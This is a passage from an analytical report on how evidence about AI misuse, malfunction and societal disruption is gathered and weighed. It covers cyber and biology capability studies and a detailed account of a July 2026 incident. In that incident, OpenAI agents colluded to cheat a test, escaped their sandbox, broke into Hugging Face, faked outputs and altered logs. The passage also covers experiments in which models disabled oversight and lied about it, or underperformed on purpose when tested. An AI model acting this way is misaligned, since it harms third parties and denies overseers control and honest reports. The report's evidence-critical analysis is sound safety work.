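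To the server's owner, the event looks like any other cyberattack, which the report treats as misuse, except that there is no human attacker to prosecute. Calling it a malfunction directs attention to the agency that oversees AI developers, while calling it a cyberattack directs attention to the national cyber agency, which may well hear of the break-in first. A report can serve both agencies by describing the case under malfunction and referring to it in the section on cyberattacks.

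In this case, DeepMind's distinction affects the remedy as well as who applies it. Shah and colleagues recommend making systems more capable as one way to reduce mistakes. But if the agent knew that its developer would object to the break-in, it was misaligned, and greater capability could make it more dangerous. If the company had also skimped on isolating the test because rivals were about to release their own agents, the case would have a structural cause too, like the Uber crash.

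Dependence on companion apps, chatbots that act as a friend or partner, is the hardest case to classify. The apps work as their makers intended, and the makers presumably do not want lonely users to become lonelier. The International AI Safety Report therefore treats companion apps under systemic risks, although the evidence on their effects is mixed. That classification suggests a role for health and education ministries. But a company may have designed its app to keep people talking, and the United Nations report warns that systems built for engagement can encourage overreliance. If the company knows this and keeps the design, its conduct comes close to misuse, which a consumer protection agency would naturally investigate. If the app encourages a user's suicidal thoughts, that is a malfunction, and a product safety regulator has reason to step in.

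Shah and colleagues list AI companions among structural risks, but companions may not fit their definition. They call a harm structural if changing one person's behaviour or one system would not have prevented it, whereas redesigning a single app might well protect its users. The label fits better when many companies compete for users' time and an app that lets people go sooner loses them to apps that keep them longer. A regulator can deal with one badly designed app, but dealing with that kind of competition requires rules that bind all the companies at once.

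## Gathering evidence on misuse

Misuse leads to harm in several steps. A model has an ability that an attacker could use. With the model's help, the attacker is more likely to succeed than with a search engine and their own skill. Someone then attempts an attack, and some attempts do damage. Researchers can usually study only one step at a time, and it is easy to mistake evidence about one step for evidence about the next.

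| Link | Usual evidence | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: what a model can do | Knowledge tests, hacking contests, attacks on simulated networks | Whether a person could get the same result out of the model, or needs it at all |
| Uplift: what the model adds for an attacker | Experiments that compare people with and without AI help | Whether anyone who wants to do harm will try |
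| Attempts: attacks that people launch | Threat intelligence, reports to cyber agencies, counts of the software flaws attackers use | Attacks that nobody noticed, and whether the others would have happened without AI |
| Harm: the damage done | Incident databases, surveys of victims | Cases that victims keep quiet about, and how much of the damage is due to AI |

The evidence on misuse is uneven. For cyberattacks, there is some evidence at every step from capability to harm. For biological weapons, nearly all the public evidence concerns capability and uplift. The harm from fraud is undisputed, but its scale is unknown.

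### Cyberattacks: what models can do

An AI system's ability to find flaws in software is the easiest thing to measure. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA, the finalists used AI systems with conventional security tools to search real programs for weaknesses. Bengio and colleagues report that one system, working without human help, found 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted, as well as some that nobody had planted.

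Planting flaws lets the organisers calculate the percentage found, since nobody knows how many flaws an ordinary program contains. But planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, and finding a flaw is only part of breaking into a system. The summary box in Bengio and colleagues' section on cyberattacks gives the 77% as a share of vulnerabilities "in real software", without mentioning that the organisers put them there. A minister who reads only the box could conclude that AI finds three quarters of all the flaws in existing programs.

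Attacks on a whole simulated network come closer to what an intruder does. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published the results of its hardest test of this kind in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026). Zero Energy is the network of a fictional company, and AISI had not planted a way into it. The model started without a login, on a computer attached to the network. It was told only to recover the scrambled form of an administrator's password for the company's research systems.

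Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a typical run took about 15 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with about 43 hours and $429 with GPT-6 Astra.

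Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Automated software protected the machines, but no security staff watched for intruders or responded to them. One Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings let the models pose as computers inside the network, so they could skip breaking in from outside. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users, which is unusual for a company today.

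Other conditions put the models at a disadvantage. Nobody steered them, and AISI thinks a human operator, a bigger budget or better supporting software could improve the results. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the network may also have been more secure than many real ones.

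The result is therefore strong evidence of capability against a network with no active defenders but, as Haigh pointed out, it is not evidence that a model can get past a good security team. He still thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own. A scientific assessment can report this judgement, but should make clear that it rests partly on his agency's knowledge of real companies' security, which AISI's test did not measure.

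Another evaluator, Irregular, was more reserved about GPT-6 Astra. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against "fully hardened targets". The model's average success at evading detection was 52%, barely above its predecessor's 51%. AISI also called its network hardened, so the two evaluators either set different standards or differed in how well they defended their targets. A summary for ministers would need to explain what "hardened" means.

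### Cyberattacks: what attackers do

No test can show whether criminals use these abilities, so assessors rely heavily on threat intelligence, which is reporting by companies or agencies on attackers they have observed. AI companies are well placed to write such reports because they can see what their customers ask for. Bengio and colleagues draw on reports by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, which describe state-linked groups using models to analyse known flaws, avoid detection and write code for hacking tools. In November 2025 one developer reported that an attacker had automated 80 to 90% of the effort in an intrusion, with people stepping in only for critical decisions.

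However, a company sees only its own users. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on a private computer leaves no trace with any provider. Companies also choose which cases to publish. A figure such as 80 to 90% describes how the attacker divided the work, but it doesn't measure uplift, because a skilled team might have carried out the same intrusion by hand, only more slowly.

Bengio and colleagues use a table that other writers could well copy, with separate columns for the trend in each type of attack, the confirmed uses of AI, and the part AI probably played in the trend. They consider it very likely that AI contributed to the rise in phishing and deepfakes. Thefts of data and passwords also rose, but they judge AI's contribution to be limited and probably secondary to other causes. Better detection can also make attacks look more frequent.

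Threat intelligence goes out of date quickly. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack in the real world. Within months, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems on their own, although this was a malfunction and no attacker had planned it.

Counts of software flaws can be used to check this evidence because they do not depend on AI companies. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* that more than 100,000 flaws had been publicly recorded in 2026 by mid-November. That is more than twice the total for 2025. The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, but the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, according to the French technology site Clubic in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026).

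If the share of flaws that are exploited holds steady while the total doubles, the number exploited doubles too. VulnCheck's counts have risen more slowly than that. The company found 884 newly exploited flaws in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026), and nearly 500 in the first half of 2026. At that rate, the total for 2026 would be about a tenth higher than for 2025.

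The two calculations disagree partly because VulnCheck's count includes old flaws that attackers have only now begun to use. Another reason may be that attackers have not yet used the flaws published in the autumn, since half of the flaws exploited in the first half of 2026 had been public for at least 80 days before anyone saw an attack on them.

Google's threat researchers, who count differently again, saw attackers exploit 141 flaws between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). The monthly rate rose by about two thirds. But by Google's count, attackers had exploited only 0.23% of the year's new flaws, about a sixth of VulnCheck's share. Because the two percentages differ so much, anyone who quotes one needs to name the company that produced it.

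Both sets of figures support the conclusion that people are finding flaws much faster than attackers are using them. VulnCheck looked at 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with the help of AI and could confirm attacks on 14, or 1.3%, roughly the rate for flaws in general. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*, Patrick Garrity, who did the analysis, concluded that AI was for now more likely to help defenders than attackers.

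That seems plausible, since researchers report flaws so that software makers can fix them. But when a flaw is published, attackers also learn where to look. In one case, an AI agent discovered a flaw for defenders, and a group of attackers exploited it within four days of its publication. Google regards such cases as an early indicator, not yet a trend, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026).

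None of these counts measures damage, because a single flaw can let an attacker into one computer or thousands. British reports come closer to measuring harm but are less exact. The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement* reports that an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions left some of its services offline for at least a week, and that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called it "AI-enabled".

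The harm in that case is beyond dispute, but the label "AI-enabled" could cover anything from a well-written phishing email to an agent that carried out the whole attack. Reports to the NCSC may also have risen sharply partly because victims had started looking for signs of AI.

### Biological and chemical weapons

Governments often classify what they know about attempts to build these weapons, so assessors have to rely mainly on evidence of capability and uplift. As evidence of capability, Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures.

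Knowledge tests of this kind are easy to repeat for every new model, so they are useful for tracking progress. But experts usually write the questions in technical language, and the model answers them on its own. A beginner may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong, and still has to do the hands-on work.

An uplift study therefore tests people and models together. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups and give both the same tasks. Both groups can use the internet, but only one can also use AI. Without random assignment, the most motivated people might choose to use AI, and researchers would credit the software for success that came from motivation. The result is often a risk ratio, the share of people who succeed with AI divided by the share who succeed without it. A ratio of 2 means AI doubles the chance of success, and a ratio of 1 means it makes no difference.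 The tasks have to be harmless substitutes that require similar skills, because a realistic experiment could break national law or the treaties that ban these weapons.

The findings depend heavily on the tasks. Early studies found little or no effect, but they were small, and the models they used are long out of date. On computer-based tasks the effect can be large. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI reached an accuracy of over 17%, against about 5% for those with only the internet. (The paper describes them as 4.16 times more accurate, but that number is a ratio of odds. Accuracy itself rose a little more than threefold.)

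*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial that studied the question in a real laboratory. The researchers ran the trial, the largest of its kind, for Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked on their own for eight weeks. The 77 people in the AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who judged the results did not know who was in which group. Before the trial started, the researchers set their main measure as the number of people who completed a set of three tasks that stand in for the laboratory work of making a virus.

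Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the set, a risk ratio of 0.79. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. With two more successes, the AI group would have had the higher rate.

The trial was too small for such difficult work. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of people to succeed without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

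They therefore combined the results of all five tasks in the trial, using a statistical model that they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and a roughly 86% probability of some benefit. People with AI also got further. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more of the AI group than of the internet group reached the step. Even so, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

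The models of mid-2025 probably gave novices in this trial modest help and were unlikely to have multiplied their success on a typical task by more than 2.6. It would be wrong to report that AI gives novices no help, or that it makes them 40% more dangerous. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, so the trial did not test whether participants could obtain them, nor did it require participants to join the tasks into one project. People with scientific training might benefit more or less than beginners, and companies have since released much stronger models. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

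The trial is also a reason for caution about an earlier official statement. In December 2025 the British government announced, in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, that AI systems were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously out of their reach. This headline finding deserves less weight than the trial because it is given without a sample size or margin of error. The two need not conflict, since the laboratory work may have been easier.

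Even a precise risk ratio would not be enough to determine how much danger there is. If one in 10,000 would-be attackers would succeed without AI, a 1.4-fold increase would add four successes for every 100,000 people who tried. Whether that is alarming depends on how many people try and how many a single success could kill, which an uplift study does not measure.

### Safeguards without proof

Several AI companies took precautions before a trial of this size existed. In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards. Its tests had not clearly shown that the model had reached the company's danger threshold, but Anthropic could not rule out that further tests would show this. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI described its safeguards for ChatGPT Agent as a "precautionary approach" taken without "definitive evidence". Google DeepMind took extra measures after its Gemini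 2.5 Deep Think model set off an early warning for chemical and biological risk.

The reasoning is that a missing filter might contribute to a mass killing, which is worse than frustrating some honest biologists with an unnecessary one. Waiting for proof could also mean waiting for an experiment that no one can legally carry out.

Such a decision shows only that the company's tests did not settle the question. A weak test settles fewer questions than a good one, so "we cannot rule it out" may reflect the quality of the test as much as the model. The decision also does not show that the safeguards work, and researchers have found ways around such filters. A report should also not count three companies' precautions as three further signs of danger, because the companies relied on the same kinds of test that the report already cites.

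Active Site's volunteers could use Claude Opus 4 without its filters, so the trial bears directly on Anthropic's decision. Anthropic said that it could not rule out meaningful help to novices. The trial's interval extends to 2.6, so the result is consistent with such help and does not show that the company was too cautious.

OpenAI reasoned the same way about hacking in 2026, when it announced before releasing Astra that it could not rule out that the model had reached its "Critical" level. A model reaches that level if, for instance, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. This time better evidence followed, from AISI's Zero Energy test, which comes close to that description except that the model had a head start inside the network and faced no defenders.

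### Fraud and fake voices

A scammer needs victims to believe that a message or voice is genuine, and researchers can test how often people are fooled. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, people who had five-minute written conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o mistook its text for a human's 77% of the time. In another study, listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. Fakes that combined video, sound and text were easier to spot.

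These figures show that the fakes are good enough to deceive. To judge how good, a reader also needs to know how often people recognised real humans as human, because someone who trusts every voice will accept every clone. Volunteers in an experiment may also be more suspicious than a father who thinks his daughter is crying on the phone. But the fraud succeeds only if he sends the money, and his bank may stop the payment. AISI has developed tests of how far text models can assist in three complex fraud and cybercrime scenarios, which should bring researchers closer to measuring uplift.

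### Persuasion

The largest experiments on manipulation concern political opinions. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues published two in 2025, and Bengio and colleagues summarise both. *Scaling Language Model Size Yields Diminishing Returns for Single-Message Political Persuasion* measured how far a single message shifted agreement with a position on a policy issue, with 25,982 participants. Messages written by AI shifted agreement by 9 percentage points, compared with 8 for messages written by humans.

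*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports on research with 76,977 participants, in which AI shifted opinions by about 12 points. Persuasiveness rose by roughly 1.8 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model. Tailoring the arguments to the individual made little or no difference, but training a model on feedback about whether it had convinced people made it more persuasive.

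The larger study had no human persuaders for comparison, so its 12 points measure how well AI can persuade but not what it adds beyond human persuasion. Experiments that include a human comparison have had varied results. In one, AI did slightly worse than real covert propaganda (21 points against 23). In another, on trivia questions, AI shifted beliefs by 17 points and human persuaders by 9. Quoting only the trivia result would make AI look far more persuasive than people, while quoting only the propaganda result would suggest that a propagandist gains nothing from AI except speed and lower costs.

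Those savings may matter less than they seem, because getting a message in front of people often costs more than writing it. Voters can also scroll past a message and hear opposing arguments, whereas volunteers in an experiment have to read what they are shown and hear no reply. So far there is little evidence of effects outside the laboratory as large as those measured in experiments. AI companies that investigated influence operations on their services found little evidence that people had shared the content widely. On Meta's platforms, AI content made up only around 1% of the material flagged as misleading during the 2024 elections. Both findings come from companies reporting on their own services, and neither would show whether a chatbot had slowly changed a user's mind in private.

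### How common the harm is

For fraud, blackmail and fake sexual images, the largest gap in the evidence is how often they happen and how much damage they do. Bengio and colleagues found plenty of documented cases, including executives who transferred millions to impostors, but no reliable statistics on either question. Most of the evidence comes from incident databases such as the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. The number of incidents it records each month has risen a great deal since 2021. Part of that rise may reflect growing interest in the subject, and the database misses the many people and companies too embarrassed to admit that a fake voice deceived them.

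Surveys can reach some of those people. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said that someone had made intimate images of them without their consent. Unlike a count of incidents, this is a rate that researchers can compare between countries and, if they repeat the survey, between years. It still leaves out anyone who doesn't know that such images of them exist.

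## Gathering evidence on malfunction

Malfunctions range from an invented fact to a system that nobody can switch off, and researchers study the two extremes differently. Chatbots make mistakes every day, so researchers have many errors to count, but it is hard to turn the count into a failure rate. Nobody is known to have permanently lost control of an AI system, so assessors of that risk have to combine theoretical arguments and laboratory experiments with a few real incidents. The best documented of these incidents happened in July 2026.

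### Measuring everyday errors

Researchers usually measure reliability by giving a model a fixed set of tasks and counting how many it gets wrong. To test factual accuracy, they ask short questions with known answers. Bengio and colleagues use one such test, SimpleQA Verified, to show that even leading models give confident wrong answers at significant rates. To test code, researchers can run the program and see whether it works. Advice is harder to score because several answers may be acceptable. Experts have to judge each reply, and a strict doctor will find more errors in medical advice than a lenient one.

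The result also depends on how a test scores a model that declines to answer. Suppose one model answers all 100 questions and gets 60 right, while another answers 60, gets 50 right and says it doesn't know the other 40. The first scores higher if only correct answers count, but it makes 40 false statements and the second makes 10. A lawyer looking for precedents would be safer with the second model, so a report should list wrong answers and unanswered questions separately.

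Assessments often cite published error rates without the test conditions. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions, but they don't name the models or say who judged the answers. The United Nations report gives equally little detail when it mentions harmful responses in 9% of interactions in its discussion of chatbots and mental health. These figures can't be used to compare chatbots' safety on the two subjects, because one counts questions and the other interactions, and the judges may have meant different things by "harmful". Neither figure measures how many people followed the advice.

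A third result is more informative because it includes a comparison. Researchers further trained language models to sound warm or empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as confirming a user's false belief or giving unsafe medical advice. Yet they scored about as well on standard benchmarks as the more reliable models, so a company that checked only those benchmarks would have missed the problem.

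### Why a test score is not a failure rate

That experiment illustrates the evaluation gap. The gap exists partly because a benchmark may not measure what its name suggests. In a multiple-choice test, a model can often find the right option through a shortcut that would not work on an open question. If the answers were on the internet, the model may have memorised them in training.

Another cause is that people use models for tasks the tests did not include. Most benchmarks are in English, for example. The United Nations report describes how machine translation into or out of Tigrinya, a language of 7 to 9 million people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A clinic there could not predict such an error from an excellent score in English.

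Errors also accumulate when an agent carries out a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time, if the errors are independent and it never corrects one. Real agents correct some mistakes, but Bengio and colleagues confirm that they fail more often on longer tasks. A low error rate on single questions is therefore a poor guide to how reliably an agent will book travel or manage a company's files.

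Showing that failures are rare takes a very large number of tests. If a system passes 300 tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that it fails less than once in 100,000 uses, a developer would need to run about 300,000 tests that resemble real use, without a single failure. This helps explain why Bengio and colleagues conclude that no combination of methods yet ensures the reliability that critical fields such as medicine require, although systems have generally become more reliable.

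The best remedy is to examine how models behave in actual use. One medical study covered more than 300,000 real interactions and found clinically unsafe or ambiguous replies from models that had done well on benchmarks. But companies usually own the records of such conversations, which contain private information. The UN panel notes that no common standard exists for analysing these records while protecting users' privacy.

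### What incident databases count

Incident databases collect reported failures. The OECD's monitor gathers news reports of events in which AI caused harm or could plausibly have done so. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) classifies reports from the public AI Incident Database by the type and severity of the harm. Writers can use both to find out what kinds of failure occur. For example, a writer can learn that an airline's chatbot promised a bereaved passenger a reduced fare that did not exist, and then look for similar cases.

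Neither database can show how often such failures happen, because news stories don't provide the total number of failures or the total number of uses. According to the UN panel, more than a billion people use conversational AI every week. If each of them asked one question a week and one answer in 10,000 was seriously wrong, there would be more than 100,000 serious errors a week, and the press would report hardly any of them.

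The trend in reported failures is no easier to interpret. If the number of users doubles and systems stay equally reliable, the number of failures doubles too. The count also depends on press interest, and may fall simply because court rulings invented by AI are no longer news. Compulsory reporting would improve the count, and providers of high-risk AI systems in the EU will have to report serious incidents. A regulator will still need figures on use to calculate a failure rate.

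### Loss of control in theory and in the laboratory

In the early days of computing, Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener both raised the worry that machines might escape human control. Bengio and colleagues set out three conditions for this to happen: a system must have abilities that could defeat human control, it must tend to use them that way, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity to do so.

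The theory is most specific about the second condition. Developers train models by rewarding results, but the reward only approximates what they want, so a model may learn to earn it in unintended ways, which is called reward hacking. A model can also learn the wrong goal. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot. A much more capable system with a wrong goal might resist being switched off, because it could not reach that goal while off. These arguments explain how control could fail but cannot establish how likely that is, and experts disagree about whether AI will ever have the necessary abilities.

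Laboratory experiments test whether models do any of these things at all. In one that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers gave models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs". The models worked under simulated oversight mechanisms. Some disabled these and, when the researchers confronted them, made false statements about what they had done. ("Deception" here describes a model's output and implies nothing about consciousness.)

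Bengio and colleagues do not give the share of runs in which this happened. Their sentence would be true whether it happened in half the runs or one in a thousand, and a minister would react very differently to those two results. A report that cites such an experiment should always include the frequency.

The experiment shows that the behaviour is possible, but it is poor evidence of how often it would occur in ordinary office use. The overseers were simulated, and the phrase "at all costs" came close to telling the model to ignore them. A model trained on thousands of stories about rebellious machines may also simply continue the story. Still, the researchers asked for a result and did not ask for lies, and users also give agents forceful instructions. Staged tests can be informative too, as car makers' crash tests are.

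### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, two OpenAI models got out of an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers while trying to cheat on a test. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other, which did most of this, was a research model that OpenAI had never meant to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) summarises the findings of a longer technical report that the company published the same day.

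OpenAI runs agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that restrict what the agents can affect. During training in May and June, agents that should have been working separately started leaving messages for one another in a shared internal service, and some reached the internet. One OpenAI team noticed signs of both in late May, but the people who later dealt with the problem did not understand what was happening. On 4 July the agents' activity caused the service to fail. Engineers rebuilt it, which also deleted the messages, and the tests resumed.

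The test was ExploitGym, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, developed to measure how well agents find and exploit flaws in software. Each agent had its own task. Of the 898 tasks, there were 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those may have had no solution. By 8 July, an agent that was stuck had set up a new message board and asked for help.

METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, later read about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July to help one another cheat. Within four hours, the agents had a way of cheating that worked throughout the test. But they had also read the Berkeley researchers' paper, and they wrongly believed that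 the automatic scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating.

Much of what the agents did next was an attempt to get round this imaginary obstacle. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, most often to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. On the way, one agent took over a program run by a customer of another company, Modal. From 11 July the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. They ran their own code on 41 servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). None of this improved their scores, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had found its answer.

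One agent paused after noting that Hugging Face was outside its task, then carried on when another agent posted the word "GO". Some agents refused to take part, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. Its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) attributes the attack to an autonomous agent system running on an unknown model. By then the company had reported the attack to the police. Its staff had first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers and blocked the requests, so the staff switched to an open-weight model on their own computers.

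Meanwhile, the agents had turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster. OpenAI discovered them only after a security alert on 19 July. It linked their activity to Hugging Face the next day and told the public on 21 July.

The damage seems to have been limited. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had tampered with its public models or datasets. Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face* that the only customer content the agents accessed there was a set of test solutions in five datasets. OpenAI found that its models had also got into four accounts on other services.

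The account of the incident changed considerably over six weeks. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) described a test in a "highly isolated environment" and called the second model "pre-release". A week later it added that it had never planned to release that model. Only the later accounts mention the message boards of May and June and the missed warning. An assessment that relied on the July statement would have described a sudden escape, although the agents had been getting round their restrictions for two months.

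### What the incident adds, and its limits

The incident partly answers the objection that experiments are artificial, because Hugging Face's servers were real and OpenAI had not designed the test to tempt agents into attacking another company. Jingxuan He, one of the researchers behind ExploitGym, had seen models cheat on it before, but only inside the sandbox. He told Doan and Anderson in *Creator of Test That OpenAI Models Tried to Cheat Sounds Alarm* that this time the models went into a third party's systems.

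It also supports the theory about rewards. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that complex cheating had become more frequent as training went on. So training had reinforced the habit, which may have made the model more likely to cheat in July. The incident also provides evidence on groups of agents, which was scarce when Bengio and colleagues wrote their report. The agent that waited for a "GO" had recognised the problem by itself but went ahead because of another agent.

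However, OpenAI had deliberately weakened the models' refusals so that it could measure their full hacking ability, and had left out protections that its customers' versions have. In later tests, OpenAI found that using the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold.

This is good evidence that the incident is a poor guide to ordinary chatbot use. It is less reassuring about AI companies, which run their newest models internally, sometimes without the usual safeguards. If agents did this in half of all runs, they would still do it in one run out of 200 after a hundredfold reduction.

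In a timeline quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face describes the whole intrusion as an attempt to cheat on the test. The incident does not show that the models wanted freedom or power. Greenblatt reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, although they tried hard to deceive the scorer. Agents had faked the output of a command in more than 7% of the transcripts, and all the fakes the investigators saw were easy to spot.

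METR and Redwood took no payment from OpenAI, but their agreement with the company limited the investigation to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in connection with the attack. They did not assess the safeguards or check OpenAI's report, so they did not verify OpenAI's claim that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI also made that claim when it already knew the attack's pattern.

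Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have since said their models also hacked real systems during pre-release testing. So the problem is not limited to OpenAI, but nobody can tell from these incidents how common it is without knowing how many tests the three companies ran.

### Models that recognise tests

Almost all the evidence on malfunction gathered before release comes from tests, which are less reliable if the model can detect that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues write that models now "regularly" detect this, but give no percentage. They quote reasoning that OpenAI's o3 generated about whether its task was a test of alignment and whether it should do badly on purpose. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual on tests of dangerous abilities after researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions.

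Passing a test is weaker evidence of safety if a dangerous model can recognise the test and behave well during it. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model would behave dangerously in use. If the test identifies 90% of dangerous models and never flags a safe one, a pass lowers that chance to about 1%. But if a dangerous model also recognises the test half the time and behaves well whenever it does, a pass lowers the chance only to about 6%. If it always recognises the test, the chance remains 10% after a pass.

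Bad results remain more useful, because a model that misbehaves in a test has at least shown that it can. But these results can also be distorted when a model recognizes that it is being tested. OpenAI's agents knew that they were taking a test, and they went further into Hugging Face because they were trying to work out what would score well. An agent that did not think about scoring might have stopped once it had an answer.

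When a model may recognise that it is being tested, evaluators can make the tests more realistic or read the reasoning that the model writes out before it acts. Reading this reasoning helps only if it reflects what the model is doing, and Bengio and colleagues warn that penalising bad behaviour can teach a model to hide it. Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity, but for closed models they need the company's permission. A report that cites a clean test result should state whether the evaluators looked for signs that the model had recognised the test, because the result deserves less confidence if they did not.

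### The February judgement and the record since

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems showed early signs of the abilities needed for loss of control, "but not at levels that would enable" it. They define loss of control strictly, as a situation in which regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. Several of the observations behind their judgement look different after July.

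| Ability | February 2026 report | OpenAI's agents, May to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone for long periods | Agents fail on longer tasks and often cannot adapt to obstacles | Pursued the same aim for days and found new routes when blocked |
| Evading oversight | Simple examples in laboratories | Faked some outputs and altered some logs, but investigators did not see them change the transcripts' source |
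| Persisting when people try to stop them | Only in certain laboratory settings | Regained internet access after a rebuild, but could not prevent the companies from ending the intrusion |

The UN panel's wording on 1 July was more alarming. It warned that the risk of losing control "grows significantly" as people give systems more freedom to act, and that current oversight could not manage this risk adequately. It also saw growing evidence that agents already violate instructions. The panel wrote this before the Hugging Face incident became public, so the incident is a fair test of its warning about oversight, and it supports that warning well. The claim about growing risk is harder to test because the panel gave neither a level of risk nor a date, so almost no event could have contradicted it.

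Bengio and colleagues assessed what systems could do, while the panel mainly assessed whether people could supervise them, so the two reports do not directly contradict each other. The February judgement still holds under the strict definition, because both companies regained control within days of discovering the intrusion. But its reassurance about long autonomous work is out of date, because OpenAI's agents kept up their efforts for days.

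OpenAI concluded in August that today's models "present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents". This does not necessarily contradict the February judgement, because the company counts its own incident as a warning of such events and does not say that control must be lost for good. A minister who reads both statements needs to know whether "loss of control" means a temporary episode, like the week in July, or something that nobody can undo.

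## Gathering evidence on societal disruption

Researchers can't experiment on a whole society the way they can give a chatbot to half their volunteers or run a model through the same test a thousand times. They can't compare the United States with a version of it in which OpenAI never released ChatGPT. To estimate what AI has done to jobs or to people's judgement, they need a substitute, usually a group of people whom AI affects less. Much of the disagreement is about whether that group is a fair comparison.

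Effects also come late, because a company may take years to reorganise its work around a new tool. Small markets react sooner. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of an online labour platform where writing jobs fell by 2%, and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%, within four months of ChatGPT's release. But clients can drop a freelancer immediately, which few employers can do with their staff. Brookings, an American think tank, warns that findings from current labour data are necessarily weak signals about the future.

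Factors other than AI also affect employment. American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Companies were still adjusting to the pandemic and to remote work, and a tax change that year stopped them from immediately deducting software development costs. Employers' own explanations are not much help. The United Nations report warns of "AI washing", meaning false or exaggerated claims about AI, which it finds particularly acute when companies attribute layoffs to AI.

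### Young workers on American payrolls

The most closely watched evidence on jobs comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. Its main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms that ADP served continuously from January 2021 to June 2026.

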